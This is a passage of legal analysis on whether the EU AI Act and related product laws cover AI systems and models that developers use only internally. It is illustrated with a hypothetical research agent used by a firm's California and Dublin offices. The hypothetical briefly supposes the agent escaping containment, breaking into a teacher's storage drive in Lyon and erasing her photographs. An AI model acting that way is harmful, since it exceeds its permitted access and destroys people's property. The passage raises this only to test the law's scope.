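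The European Commission covers some harder cases in its guide to the directive, updated in April 2024. A factory owner who links several machines into one production line becomes the manufacturer of the line. A company that moves a machine from a plant outside the EU to one inside puts it into service in the EU for the first time, even if the machine has run abroad for years. Under a similar rule for AI, the example developer would put its agent into service in the EU when the Dublin staff started using it, even though it had already used the agent in California.

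A manufacturer may need to test a machine before it complies with the law. The Commission treats this testing as part of manufacturing if the period is short and the manufacturer keeps full control, including over the people involved. But the manufacturer must not use the testing period for production to get around the law. AI developers often make the distinction between testing and production less clear by letting staff work with a model that is still in training and evaluation.

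The directive also excludes machinery specially designed for research and for temporary use in laboratories. The Commission interprets this exclusion as covering only equipment built for a particular project that will go out of use when the project ends, not machines permanently installed for general research. The example developer's agent is more like the permanent machines because it moves from one experiment to the next.

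The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) will replace the directive on 20 January 2027 (*The Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, from the compliance blog Cegate, 2026). It keeps the own-use rule and states it more clearly. It defines a manufacturer as someone who makes machinery and either markets it under their own name or "puts those products into service for its own use" (Article 3(18)).

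The new regulation also deals more directly with software. Manufacturers must keep the technical file for at least ten years after putting a machine into service. They must give an authority the source code in that file if it makes a reasoned request and needs the code to check compliance. An authority could therefore examine the control software of a machine that its maker has never offered to anyone. It could not use this power to examine the research agent, because machinery must generally have at least one moving part.

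### Pressure equipment and explosive atmospheres

Two 2014 directives also cover products that manufacturers make for their own use. Directive 2014/68/EU covers pressure equipment such as boilers and gas tanks, and Directive 2014/34/EU covers equipment for places where gas or dust could explode. Both define a manufacturer as someone who makes a product, or has it designed or made, and either markets it under their own name or "uses it for his own purposes". Article 6 of each directive requires manufacturers to meet the essential safety requirements when they use their products for their own purposes. A chemical company that builds a pressure vessel for its own plant therefore has to meet the same design requirements as a company that sells one.

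The pressure equipment directive also lets member states authorise user inspectorates, which are inspection bodies within industrial groups. A user inspectorate can assess equipment in place of a notified body, but the equipment may not carry the CE marking and only the group's own establishments may use it. The group must apply a common safety policy to the design, manufacture, inspection, maintenance and use of its equipment.

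### Medical devices made in hospitals

Hospitals make some of their own devices because manufacturers don't sell what their patients need. Until 2021, EU law left these devices largely unregulated. The previous directive on medical devices did not regulate in-house development at all, according to *Applying and validating a quality management system for in-house developed medical software*. British hospitals were then subject to the EU rules. Their nuclear medicine departments understood the law not to apply to software that only they used, and it became common for them to write their own, for example to calculate kidney function and radiation doses, according to the *UK national survey on nuclear medicine in-house clinical software*.

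Regulation (EU) 2017/745, which has applied since May 2021, closed this gap in two steps. Article 5(4) provides that devices manufactured and used within health institutions "shall be considered as having been put into service". The regulation defines putting into service as the stage at which a device is first available to its final user, ready for use, on the EU market. Without Article 5(4), a hospital that uses its own device could have argued that it had not made the device available to anyone or entered any market.

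Article 5(5) then exempts the hospital from most of the regulation. The device must still meet the relevant general safety and performance requirements in Annex I, and the hospital must satisfy eight conditions:

- It does not transfer the device to another legal entity.
- It makes and uses the device under an appropriate quality management system.
- It justifies in its documentation why no equivalent device on the market meets the patients' specific needs, or does so well enough.
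- It gives the authority information about the device on request, including its reasons for making, modifying and using it.
- It publishes a declaration that identifies the hospital and the device and confirms that the device meets the Annex I requirements, or explains which ones it does not fully meet.
- It documents the manufacturing facility and process, the design, the performance data and the intended purpose in enough detail for the authority to check compliance.
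- It takes all necessary measures to ensure that every device follows that documentation.
- It reviews experience from clinical use and takes any necessary corrective action.

The exemption does not cover industrial-scale manufacture. Member states may inspect hospitals' activities and restrict particular types of device. If a hospital meets the conditions, its devices do not need a CE marking, and Team-NB, the association of notified bodies, confirms that no notified body takes part in the assessment.

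The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on the health institution exemption under Article 5(5)* (2023) explains how national authorities understand these conditions. The group consists of member state representatives, and its guidance is not binding. Under the guidance, hospital staff may use in-house software remotely, as long as the hospital does not make it available to another legal entity. An app that patients use at home does not qualify for the exemption. Several hospitals can form one legal entity if they share an organisational number, a quality system and a healthcare strategy. A single hospital building can also house several legal entities.

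A hospital should search the market before it first makes a device and keep checking for alternatives afterwards. If a CE-marked device is at least equivalent and meets the patients' needs, the hospital should begin to switch. It cannot use the exemption for a device it makes purely for financial reasons. The example developer would fail that condition, since it keeps its agent in-house to gain a commercial advantage.

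Once a device is in routine use, authorities can ask for more information, including the number of units made, performance results, complaints and incidents. The Medical Device Coordination Group says industrial scale should be judged case by case, based on factors such as volume, commercial aspects and the manufacturing process. It notes that a laboratory does not automatically reach industrial scale by analysing many samples with its own test. By the same logic, a hospital program that processes thousands of scans could still qualify for the in-house exemption.

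Hospitals already use this route for AI. *Collaborative and Cooperative Hospital “In-House” Medical Device Development and Implementation* describes three AI systems developed in a German hospital setting, each with its own intended purpose and patient group. EU law therefore already has a working rule for AI that makers build for their own use, but it covers only health institutions that use the AI for medical purposes.

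It is hard to tell how well hospitals comply, because they need no prior approval from a notified body and are exempt from registering the device in the EU's central database. Some conditions are also vague. The regulation does not specify what makes a quality management system appropriate, so the coordination group refers hospitals to the rules for commercial manufacturers as a guide. *Core Legal Challenges for Medical 3D Printing in the EU* raises other questions, such as whether a hospital loses the exemption if a commercial partner prints devices on its premises, and whether faster delivery counts as better performance.

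The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would relax the conditions. A hospital could transfer a device to another health institution if public health, patient safety or patient health justified it, or to deal with a public health emergency. Hospitals would no longer have to give authorities information about a device's manufacture, only about its use. For diagnostic tests, the proposal would drop the condition that no equivalent product is on the market. LabMed, a British association for laboratory medicine, notes in its comparison of the old and new texts that if a hospital transferred a test, both institutions would have to keep it traceable and the recipient would have to report incidents to the maker.

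Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, welcome the help for hospitals but doubt that the conditions would restrain software. A developer can always add a feature, so it is easy to argue that no equivalent product exists. Every medical device is meant to benefit patients' health, so that ground could justify almost any transfer. If an equivalent appeared on the market, the hospital could keep its own device for ten more years. They also warn that a commercial developer could supply software for a hospital to put into service under its own responsibility, and so reach patients without a conformity assessment of its own.

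A draft report in the European Parliament goes further than the Commission and would abolish the public declaration. The proposal was still under negotiation when Freyer and colleagues assessed it in August 2026. Abolishing the declaration would make the rule much weaker, because it is the only one of the eight conditions through which outsiders learn that a device exists. An authority can request information about a device only if it knows or suspects that the hospital has one.

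### Laws that apply before there is a product

Obligations under REACH, the EU's 2006 regulation on chemicals, can apply before a substance is sold or even used. Under Article 6, a company that manufactures or imports one tonne or more of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency. Article 5 prohibits both manufacture and marketing without a required registration. The company must submit data on the substance's properties, with more required at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes a year. There are exceptions, including some for research.

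REACH also covers some chemicals that never leave the factory. A company may make a substance only to turn it into another substance on the same site. If the company isolates the first substance during the process, Article 17 requires it to register that substance from one tonne a year. The company can submit much less information if it confirms that it rigorously contains the substance by technical means throughout its life cycle. Like the hospital rule, Article 17 reduces the duties on a company that keeps a product to itself but does not remove them.

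Directive 2009/41/EC regulates work with genetically modified micro-organisms in laboratories and other closed facilities. It applies to the activity itself, which includes modifying, growing, storing, transporting, destroying or otherwise using the organisms under containment. Whoever is responsible for the work must first assess its risks to people and the environment and place it in one of four classes, from negligible to high risk. The class determines the containment measures. If the class is in doubt, the stricter measures apply unless the authority agrees that there is enough evidence for the weaker ones.

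A laboratory must notify the authority before it first uses premises for this work. It may then begin work in the lowest class. For low-risk work in new premises, it normally has to wait 45 days, during which the authority can object. Moderate- or high-risk work needs written consent. The laboratory must report accidents immediately, and an emergency plan must be in place before work begins if a containment failure could cause serious danger outside the premises. These duties apply whether or not anyone intends to sell anything.

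### Sites, inspectors and standards

All these rules depend on a place that an authority can visit. A factory machine has a fixed location, and labour inspectors may already have reasons to enter the building. Hospitals are known institutions under public supervision. A chemical plant that makes a tonne of a substance has tanks, deliveries and waste. A laboratory has to identify its premises before it starts work.

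An inspector who visited the example developer's Dublin office would find engineers and laptops. The model might run in California, and the company could move it to another data centre without changing anything the Dublin staff see. The inspector would have to rely on logs, permissions and test results, all of which the company produces and controls. Authorities can regulate hospital software without a physical object to inspect, but they do so mainly through documents, and a hospital has less reason than an AI company to treat its methods as trade secrets.

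An inspector also needs a standard to compare the product with. Standards for saws specify guards and stopping times, and an inspector can check both. There is no equally settled standard for how much network access a research agent may have, or for which tests show that it will stay within its permissions. Hospitals have had difficulty with the word "appropriate", even though they can borrow from an established system for commercial devices.

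Machines also change more slowly than AI agents. The new machinery regulation covers digital changes, but they count as substantial only if the manufacturer did not plan them, they affect safety, and they require new protective measures of certain kinds. An AI company can replace the model behind an agent overnight, so the agent that staff use a month after the date of first use might be very different from the one they started with.

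The directive on micro-organisms is the closest of these laws to the problem of an escaping AI agent, because its purpose is to contain something dangerous. But a laboratory can usually estimate the danger from what biologists know about the original organism and the inserted genes, whereas AI developers often discover what a model can do only by running it. Containment also interferes more with AI work, since a research agent could not do its job without access to code, computers and data.

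AI has a counterpart to REACH's tonnage threshold. Developers can estimate the computation used in training, and the AI Act already has a threshold based on it. An authority could apply such a threshold without waiting for a release. Regulators cannot tell from the amount of computation what a model can do or which systems it can access, but tonnage is also a poor guide to toxicity, so REACH requires data on each substance's hazards.

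## Does a developer put an AI system into service when only its own staff use it?

A developer probably puts an AI system into service under the AI Act when it lets its own staff in the EU use it. Unlike the Cyber Resilience Act, the AI Act includes own use in its definition of putting into service, and the European Commission considers that this covers in-house systems. The case is much weaker if only staff outside the EU have access. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) treats the whole question as open.

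### From provider to putting into service

Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to providers "placing on the market or putting into service AI systems" in the EU, whether they are based there or elsewhere. For general-purpose AI models, it mentions only placing on the market, so whether the Act applies to the model inside the research agent is a separate question from whether it applies to the agent.

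The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It changed other parts of Article 2, but the comparison of old and new wording on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2* page shows no change to points (a) to (c) of the first paragraph, which contain the three routes by which the Act could reach an internal system. Little should be inferred from this, because the legislators wanted to simplify compliance and may not have thought about internal use at all.

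The research agent is clearly an AI system. Article 3(1) covers machine-based systems that work with some autonomy and infer from their input how to generate outputs, such as content, recommendations or decisions. Pistillo points out that this definition applies whether the input comes from customers or staff.

It is less obvious that the company is a provider. Under Article 3(3), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and then places it on the market or puts it into service "under its own name or trademark". Since the example developer has not placed the agent on the market, it becomes the agent's provider only by putting it into service.

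The company might object that the agent has no name or trademark, only a project code that staff use. EU laws on machinery and pressure equipment link the maker's name only to marketing, whereas the AI Act also links it to putting into service. But the Act's reference to a name or trademark is more likely meant to identify who is responsible for a system than to require a brand. The agent belongs to the company and carries nobody else's name. If branding were essential, any company could keep its internal tools outside the Act by not naming them.

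### Supplying a system to oneself

Article 3(11) defines putting into service as the supply of an AI system for first use, either directly to the deployer or "for own use in the Union", and requires that the supply be for the system's intended purpose. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its authority, other than for personal purposes. In *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*, the law firm Paul, Weiss takes "own use" to mean the provider's own use, which is the natural reading.

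Pistillo, of Apollo Research, makes the fullest case that "putting into service" covers internal systems. Several EU product laws define making available on the market as a form of supply, so Pistillo reads the undefined word "supply" as "making available". A provider can put a system into service without charging for it, and Article 2 does not expressly exclude internal use. On Pistillo's reading, a developer anywhere in the world puts a system into service when it makes the system available for its own use in the EU.

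The step from "supply" to "making available" is the weakest part of the argument. The Commission's Blue Guide requires at least two persons for making available on the market. If "supply" in Article 3(11) also required two persons, the company would need someone else to supply the agent to, and the argument would fail.

However, Pistillo's conclusion doesn't depend on that step. If supply always required a second person, no provider could supply a system for its own use, and the words "for own use" in the definition would have no effect. Courts generally prefer a reading that gives every part of a definition some effect.

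A company could reply that the words still have an effect when a contractor supplies a system to the business that commissioned it, for that business to use. The definition of provider does cover someone who "has an AI system" developed. But it treats building a system and ordering one in the same way, and it would be strange if a bank had a provider's duties for a system it ordered from a software firm but not for the same system built by its own engineers.

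The bank example also shows why legislators might have wanted to cover own use. The bank's credit-scoring system can lead to people being refused loans, even though the bank never gives the system to anyone. If own use didn't count, the bank could avoid a provider's duties by building the system itself instead of buying it. The research agent does not make decisions about the public, but Article 3(11) is not limited to systems that do.

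The Commission shares Pistillo's conclusion. Its non-binding guidelines of February 2025 cover the AI practices that Article 5 of the Act prohibits. According to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection think tank, the guidelines interpret putting into service to cover both supply to third parties and "in-house development or deployment". The law firms Freshfields and Paul, Weiss report the same interpretation. The guidelines concern only prohibited practices, but the definitions in Article 3 apply to the whole Act, so the Commission would find it hard to defend a narrower meaning elsewhere.

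The Future of Privacy Forum considers this a significant extension of the definition and sees a conflict with Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development before a system goes into service. The objection is fair for the word "development", because a system that engineers are still building is not yet in use. It is much weaker for "deployment", because the Act mentions own use.

### The end user and the date of first use

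The Commission's general description of putting into service, in the Blue Guide, refers to an "end user", a term that suggests the last person in a supply chain. The example developer could argue that an internal system has no supply chain and therefore no end user.

The argument has little chance of success, because the AI Act's own definition refers to a deployer and to own use but not to an end user. Even in the Blue Guide, the Commission counts first use by a company's employees as putting into service.

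Article 3(11) requires supply rather than use, which may matter more for the date. Suppose the company opens accounts for its Dublin engineers on Monday, but none of them gives the agent a task until Thursday. On the Act's wording, the company probably put the agent into service on Monday. Any duty that a provider must meet before putting a system into service would then be due before anyone in Dublin had tried the agent.

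The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 on high-risk AI systems fit this reading. The law firm Arthur Cox reports in *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems* that a provider must assess a system's intended use before putting it into service, and that a system can be high-risk even if nobody has used it.

### The purpose of an internal tool

Article 3(12) defines intended purpose as the use that the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as specified in the provider's instructions for use, promotional or sales material, and technical documentation. A company normally produces all of these for a system it sells, but for an internal agent it may have only a page on the staff website and a list of permissions.

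The company could therefore argue that the agent has no intended purpose in the legal sense, so nobody can put it into service. Pistillo replies that if a provider intends to use a system internally, that is arguably its intended purpose. This reply leaves out the definition's reliance on documents. Still, the company's internal documents may well be enough to establish an intended purpose, because staff need some guidance on how to use the agent and engineers have to record what it may access. A court is also unlikely to let a company escape the Act by failing to document the agent's purpose.

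Another difficulty is that staff use the agent for code, experiments and reports, and could ask it for almost anything. But Article 3(66) defines general-purpose AI systems, which can serve a variety of purposes, and the Future of Privacy Forum reports that the Commission applies the Act's prohibitions to them as well as to systems with a specific purpose.

A vague purpose could even add to the company's duties. According to the legal newsletter datalawgy, in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, the Commission would treat a provider as intending high-risk uses if the provider presented its system as broadly applicable without consistently excluding them. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not help if the provider's examples encouraged them.

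The provider still has considerable control over its system's purpose. Suppose an engineer in Dublin finds an experimental version of the agent on a shared server and uses it to fix some code. If the company had not approved that version for any work, it could fairly argue that it neither supplied the agent for use nor intended this use. That argument would be weaker if managers knew about the practice and let it continue.

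### Own use "in the Union"

Whether a company based outside the EU puts an AI system into service by using it internally depends largely on the words "in the Union" in Article 3(11). Pistillo writes that their interpretation remains unclear, and cites staff access from a developer's EU offices as an example of own use in the Union. The words could refer to where the company is based, where the computers are or where the system's users are.

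The company's location is the least plausible answer, because Article 2(1)(a) also applies to providers from third countries. The location of the computers would be easy to establish but would lead to odd results. A company with hundreds of staff using a system in Paris could avoid the own-use rule by renting servers in Virginia, while a company whose staff all worked in Texas would come under the rule if it rented servers in Sweden.

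The Commission's view of online supply also suggests that the location of the servers is not decisive. Freshfields reports that, under the Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices, a company can place an AI system on the market by giving customers access through a cloud service or an API. If a customer in Dublin can receive a system by logging in to a server abroad, an employee in Dublin presumably can too. The Cyber Resilience Act, by contrast, does not cover software merely because people in the EU can log in to it.

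The location of the users is therefore the most convincing test, though it leaves some cases unclear. An engineer from California might open the agent on a laptop during a week in Dublin. Under Article 3(11), the company puts the agent into service only if it supplies it for use in the EU, and one traveller's login is poor evidence of that. The evidence would be stronger if staff regularly worked from the EU and the company did not block their access.

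It is harder to determine where an agent is used when it works alone for days. Suppose an engineer in California gives an agent a task, and it then runs experiments for a week on rented computers in Sweden. Under the user test, this is not own use in the EU, because the only user is in California, even though most of the activity is in the EU. But an authority could reasonably argue that the test was made for tools that people operate directly.

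### Deployers located in the EU

Article 2(1)(b) applies the Act to deployers that "have their place of establishment or are located within the Union", regardless of where the system was built or whether anyone has put it into service. Pistillo argues that a developer using its own system can be a deployer, because the definition of deployer does not restrict the kind of professional use.

The deployer is more naturally the company than its employees, because employees normally use a company's tools under its authority. Pistillo suggests, however, that a foreign developer's technical staff in the EU could qualify. If the company is the deployer, it has to be established or located in the EU, and the example developer has its headquarters in California and only a branch in Dublin.

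The Act does not define "place of establishment", which in the singular could mean a company's head office. The words "or are located" must cover something more, and an office where engineers work every day is an obvious candidate. On that reading, the Dublin branch would be enough.

Taken literally, this route could bring a whole company's AI use under the Act because of one small office in Dublin, including tools that only its California staff can open. The branch and the California headquarters are the same legal person, and Article 2(1)(b) does not require the use to take place in the EU. A court would probably limit the route to use by the EU office, because otherwise the separate rule for companies in third countries in Article 2(1)(c) would add nothing for any foreign company with a European branch.

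The case would be simpler if the Dublin office were a separate subsidiary, because it would then be a deployer established in the EU. The parent would put the agent into service under the first part of Article 3(11) by supplying the agent directly to that deployer, and the question of own use would not arise.

### Output used in the EU

Article 2(1)(c) covers providers and deployers in third countries where "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union", even if the system itself remains abroad. The European Commission's *Recital 22* page gives the example of an EU company that hires a foreign firm to process data from the EU with a high-risk AI system and send back the results. Without this rule, the EU company could benefit from a system that the Act did not cover. The rule's stated aims are to prevent circumvention and to protect people in the EU.

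Pistillo applies the rule to a developer that uses a highly capable system outside the EU to accelerate AI research. The developer shares the system's research output with staff in the EU, who use it in their own work. The wording supports this reading, since output includes content and recommendations and does not have to pass from one company to another. But the situation differs from the recital's example, because nobody has outsourced anything and a report on training methods may not affect anyone in the EU except the engineers who read it.

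The rule's drafting is also flawed. The rule is supposed to cover systems that nobody has placed on the market or put into service in the EU, but a company becomes a provider only by doing one of those things. Its own use counts as putting a system into service only if that use is "in the Union". On a strict reading, a company that uses its agent only in California is therefore not a provider.

The company would still be a deployer, because that definition has no geographical limit. A court could also interpret "provider" more loosely in Article 2(1)(c), which expressly mentions providers in third countries. The classification matters because the Act gives providers and deployers different duties.

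Article 2(1)(c) and its recital also differ in wording. The article requires that the output "is used" in the EU, while the recital applies the Act "to the extent" that the output "is intended to be used" there. Suppose an employee in California breaks company rules by forwarding one of the agent's reports to a friend in the Dublin office, who acts on it. The output is used in the EU, though the company never intended this. The Act may apply, because a recital cannot override an article, but a court could rely on the recital to excuse a company that had taken reasonable care.

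It is harder to say how long something remains the output of an AI system. The research agent writes code, which is a kind of content, and some of it may end up in the desktop app that customers run in the EU. If running the app counts as using the agent's output, Article 2(1)(c) would cover the internal coding tools of almost every software company that sells in Europe, which the legislators probably did not intend.

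The recital's example suggests a narrower reading. In that example, the company in the EU receives the AI system's actual results and uses them for the activity it had outsourced. An engineer in Dublin who follows the agent's recommendation does something similar, whereas a customer who opens the app is using a finished product. The company's next model is even further from the example, because the agent may only have helped design the training run that produced it. But Article 2(1)(c) does not state this limit, and a developer that sells software in the EU cannot be sure that a court would add it.

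### The example developer in three variants

The table shows how the three routes apply to the research agent, assuming that the agent is past the development stage and that none of the Act's research exclusions applies.

| Variant | Own use in the EU, Article 2(1)(a) | Deployer in the EU, Article 2(1)(b) | Output used in the EU, Article 2(1)(c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only staff in California use the agent, and Dublin receives no results | No | Probably not | Only if code inside products counts as output |
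| Staff in Dublin use it as well | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| Only staff in California use it, but they send results to Dublin | Probably not | Probably not | Probably |

If only the California staff use the agent and its results stay in California, the company has a good case that the Act does not apply to the agent. To argue otherwise, an authority would have to rely on the Dublin branch, which had nothing to do with the agent, or on the code in the company's products. Both arguments have some support in the Act's text, but either would greatly extend the Act's reach.

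Once the Dublin engineers have accounts, the company supplies the agent for its own use by people in the EU. To avoid a finding that it has put the agent into service, it would need a court to disregard either the words "own use" or the Commission's interpretation of them. It also could not easily limit its duties as a provider to Dublin, because the Act regulates the system and both offices use the same one. If it gave Dublin a separate version with fewer abilities, it could argue that it had put only that version into service.

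In the third variant, the California staff send the Dublin office a weekly report in which the agent recommends experiments, and the engineers there carry them out. The company intends the output for use in the EU, so the difference between the article and the recital does not help it. Its position would be better if a researcher in California read the agent's work, reached their own conclusions and sent those to Dublin. At some point the Dublin engineers would be using a colleague's ideas rather than the output of an AI system, but the Act does not define that point.

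### Keeping the agent away from Dublin

A company outside the EU could avoid the own-use rule fairly easily by denying its EU staff access. The example developer already controls who can open the agent, so it would only have to remove the Dublin accounts and block logins from the EU. Recital 22 does not make this a breach. The legislators tried to prevent circumvention by covering output used in the EU, but they did not require companies to give EU staff access.

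Keeping the agent's output away from the Dublin office is harder. If engineers in both offices work on the same code, those in Dublin will read, run and change what the agent wrote within hours. The company would have to split the code or stop the Dublin office from working on anything the agent had touched. It would also have to check research notes, test results and internal messages. If the Dublin office handled only sales and legal work, the company could do all this with little disruption. If it had a large research team there, the loss could be considerable, because those researchers would have to work without a tool their colleagues used every day.

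The company could also move its researchers to London or Zurich. Both cities are outside the EU, so they could use the agent there without putting it into service in the EU. As long as they did not send its output to colleagues in Dublin, the company would be in the same position as in the first variant.

Authorities would struggle to check any of this from outside the company. A customer can report that a product is on sale, but only the company knows which employees can open an internal tool, and its own logs are the main evidence. An authority might first learn about the agent from an employee or after an accident.

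Denying access to EU staff would also do little to protect anyone else in the EU. An agent that only the California staff used could still break into the teacher's storage drive in Lyon and erase her photographs. Article 2(1)(c) would probably not apply, because the break-in would affect someone in the EU without anyone there using the agent's output.

A developer based in Paris could not avoid the Act in the same way. Even if only its London branch used an internal system, the developer would remain a deployer established in the EU under Article 2(1)(b). To avoid the Act, it would have to transfer the work to a separate foreign company and keep the output out of the EU, whereas a Californian competitor without EU staff would not have to change anything.

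## Does the AI Act reach a general-purpose model that is never released?

The European Commission reads the AI Act as applying to an unreleased general-purpose model with systemic risk once the developer builds it into a system that its own staff in the EU use. A court might disagree, because the Act's articles cover a developer's own use of AI systems but not of models, and the Commission relies on a recital to fill that gap. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) warns companies not to assume that keeping a model in-house puts it out of scope.

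### One trigger for models, two for systems

Article 2(1)(a) covers AI systems that a provider merely puts into service, but it covers general-purpose models only once a provider places them on the market. Likewise, Article 3(11) defines putting into service for AI systems alone, and under Article 3(3) a company becomes the provider of a model only by placing it on the market. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) quote Article 3(3) without the words about putting into service, presumably because those words do not apply to models.

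Articles 2(1)(b) and 2(1)(c) do not bring an unreleased model within the Act either, because the first concerns deployers of AI systems and the second concerns the output of AI systems. A model can therefore fall under the Act only through Article 2(1)(a), while a system can do so through several provisions.

The example developer's research agent could thus fall under the Act while the model inside it does not. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* explains that the rules for systems depend on what people use the system for, whereas the rules for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, whatever its eventual use. Only the rules for models require a developer to assess systemic risk.

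Under Article 3(10), which follows the 2008 template, making a model available means supplying it commercially for distribution or use "on the Union market". The company has not supplied the stronger model to anyone. If a court had only the articles to rely on, the model would probably fall outside the Act, like the workshop saw under a law that does not mention own use.

### Recital 97, sentence by sentence

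The argument for coverage starts from *Recital 97* in the AI Act's preamble, though the first part of the recital adds little to the articles. It distinguishes general-purpose models from systems and lists ways of placing a model on the market: libraries, programming interfaces, direct downloads and physical copies. Each ordinarily involves a recipient outside the company. The recital then states that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. It adds that the rules for models should also apply when a model forms part of a system, and that providers' duties should begin once the model is on the market.

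The next sentence adds that a model "should be considered to be placed on the market" if its provider builds it into its own system and makes that system available on the market or puts it into service. Putting into service includes own use, so a company could place a model on the market without supplying it to anyone else. The word "considered" suggests that the legislators knew they were treating a different event as placing on the market.

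The same sentence provides that the duties for models "should continue to apply" alongside those for systems. There would be no need to treat the model as placed on the market if it were already there. This counts against a developer who argues from the word "continue" that the model must have reached the market already, and that the sentence only stops the duties from lapsing when the model becomes part of a system.

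As an exception, the duties for models should "in any case not apply" when a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect the rights of natural persons. A company that has its model summarise the minutes of staff meetings would normally qualify. It would not qualify if the model sorted job applications, because that affects the applicants, or screened every customer's request before a paid chatbot could answer.

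The exception is some evidence that the legislators thought the Act covered internal use, since otherwise they would have had nothing to exempt. It is not conclusive, because legislators sometimes add an exception only to reassure people, and the phrase "in any case" suggests they may have done so here.

The sentence directly after the exception states that general-purpose models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations" because of their potential for serious harm. Given its position and its reason for treating the most capable models more strictly, the natural reading is that the exception does not cover them.

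Read in isolation, "always" could bring a model with systemic risk under the Act as soon as it existed, even if nobody used it. That would make the market trigger in Article 2(1)(a) meaningless for the most capable models. The word "relevant" also allows a narrower reading, in which an obligation still applies only after the event that normally triggers it.

The end of the recital covers models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Article 3(63) excludes these models from the definition of a general-purpose model. This exclusion raises separate problems for a research agent.

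### How the Commission reads the recital

In its questions and answers, which predate the guidelines, the European Commission treats a model as placed on the market if its provider integrates it into its own system and puts that system into service. It then describes an exception that applies if the model is used only for internal processes that are not essential to any product or service for third parties, nobody's rights are affected, and the model does not have systemic risk. The first two conditions come from the recital's description of the exception. The Commission thus uses the "always" sentence to exclude models with systemic risk from the exception, not to remove the requirement that the model be integrated into a system that is put into service.

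The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 are harder to interpret. They give nine examples of placing a model on the market. Eight involve ordinary channels to people outside the company, such as cloud services and app stores. The ninth is a model that a company uses in an internal process, if that process is essential to a product or service for outsiders or affects people's rights "in the Union".

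The Commission's wording states the recital's exception in reverse. A company can use the exception only if its internal processes are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights, so it loses the exception if either condition fails. The Commission has also added the words "in the Union" to the recital's wording.

The ninth example was added between April and July 2025. In April, the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, circulated a draft in its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025). The draft quoted the recital's exception and the "always" sentence, but none of its examples concerned internal processes. The corresponding example was a model that a provider builds into products or services it makes available on the market.

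A separate passage of the guidelines repeats the recital's sentence on integration but omits the exception. Applied literally, it would make the condition in the ninth example almost pointless, because nearly every model that staff use is part of some system. The two passages fit together best if the condition protects developers of ordinary general-purpose models, while models with systemic risk count as placed on the market whenever they are part of a system in service. The questions and answers give the same result.

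But the Commission does not quote the "always" sentence in this part of the guidelines. A developer could therefore argue that the ninth example, with its condition, is now the Commission's whole position on internal use and replaces the older questions and answers. The Commission weakens that argument by introducing the passage on integration as covering special cases "in addition to" its list of examples.

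The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They still matter more in practice than most guidance, because the European Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models and has announced that it will base enforcement on the guidelines. The Commission has been able to enforce those rules with fines since 2 August 2026, according to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

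The European Commission has promised to update the guidelines as necessary. Its publication page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), lists only the version of 18 July 2025. The Commission's separate FAQ on the guidelines repeats the ninth example, including its condition.

### Models inside internal systems

Pistillo finds the argument from integration the most persuasive of those for covering internal models. Staff can do little with a bare model, so a developer builds it into a system to make it useful. When the developer puts that system into service for its own use in the EU, the model counts as placed on the market under recital 97, and Article 2(1)(a) applies to it.

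Pistillo gives the example of AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind built around its Gemini models. The company says the agent improved the efficiency of its data centres, its chip design and its AI training, including the training of the models that AlphaEvolve runs on. On this argument, the Act would leave out only internal models that were not part of any system in service. Pistillo considers that gap small, and it is hard to think of a model that staff rely on every day but that lacks even an interface.

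This argument works only if the recital has the binding force of an article. In *Nilsson* (C-162/97), the Court of Justice held in 1998 that a preamble has no binding legal force and cannot justify departing from an act's provisions. In later cases, including *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (2005) and *Karen Millen Fashions* (2014), it also held that a recital cannot support an interpretation clearly contrary to the wording of the articles. Pistillo lists further judgments in this line, up to *Secab* in 2026.

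Pistillo cites *Casa Fleischhandels* (1989) for the proposition that a recital may cast light on a legal rule. In the same sentence of that judgment, however, the Court added that a recital cannot itself be such a rule. The legislators gave systems two triggers and models one, and a developer would argue that the Commission is treating recital 97 as a rule to supply the missing trigger.

The developer could also turn Pistillo's reasoning against this argument. Recital 109 appears to exempt anyone who merely uses a model for scientific research, whereas Article 2(6) exempts only models specifically developed for that purpose. Pistillo relies on the *Nilsson* line of cases to reject the recital's broader exemption. It is not obvious why a recital should be able to widen the Act if, on this reasoning, it cannot narrow it.

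The answer depends on whether recital 97 contradicts the articles or explains them. Recital 109 omits a condition that Article 2(6) plainly contains, whereas recital 97 concerns the meaning of "supply", which the Act does not define. Article 3(11) refers to supplying a system "for own use", so supply under the Act does not always require a second person. If the word can have two meanings, a court may use the preamble to determine which one the legislators intended for models.

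This answer does not account for the words "on the Union market". Article 3(11) refers to own use "in the Union", but Article 3(10) requires distribution or use on the market, and a tool on a company's private network is not on a market in any ordinary sense. Pistillo speculates that the legislators may have seen no need to give models a second trigger in Article 2 because integration already served that purpose. That is possible, but the scope of a law that carries fines would normally be set in its articles rather than its preamble.

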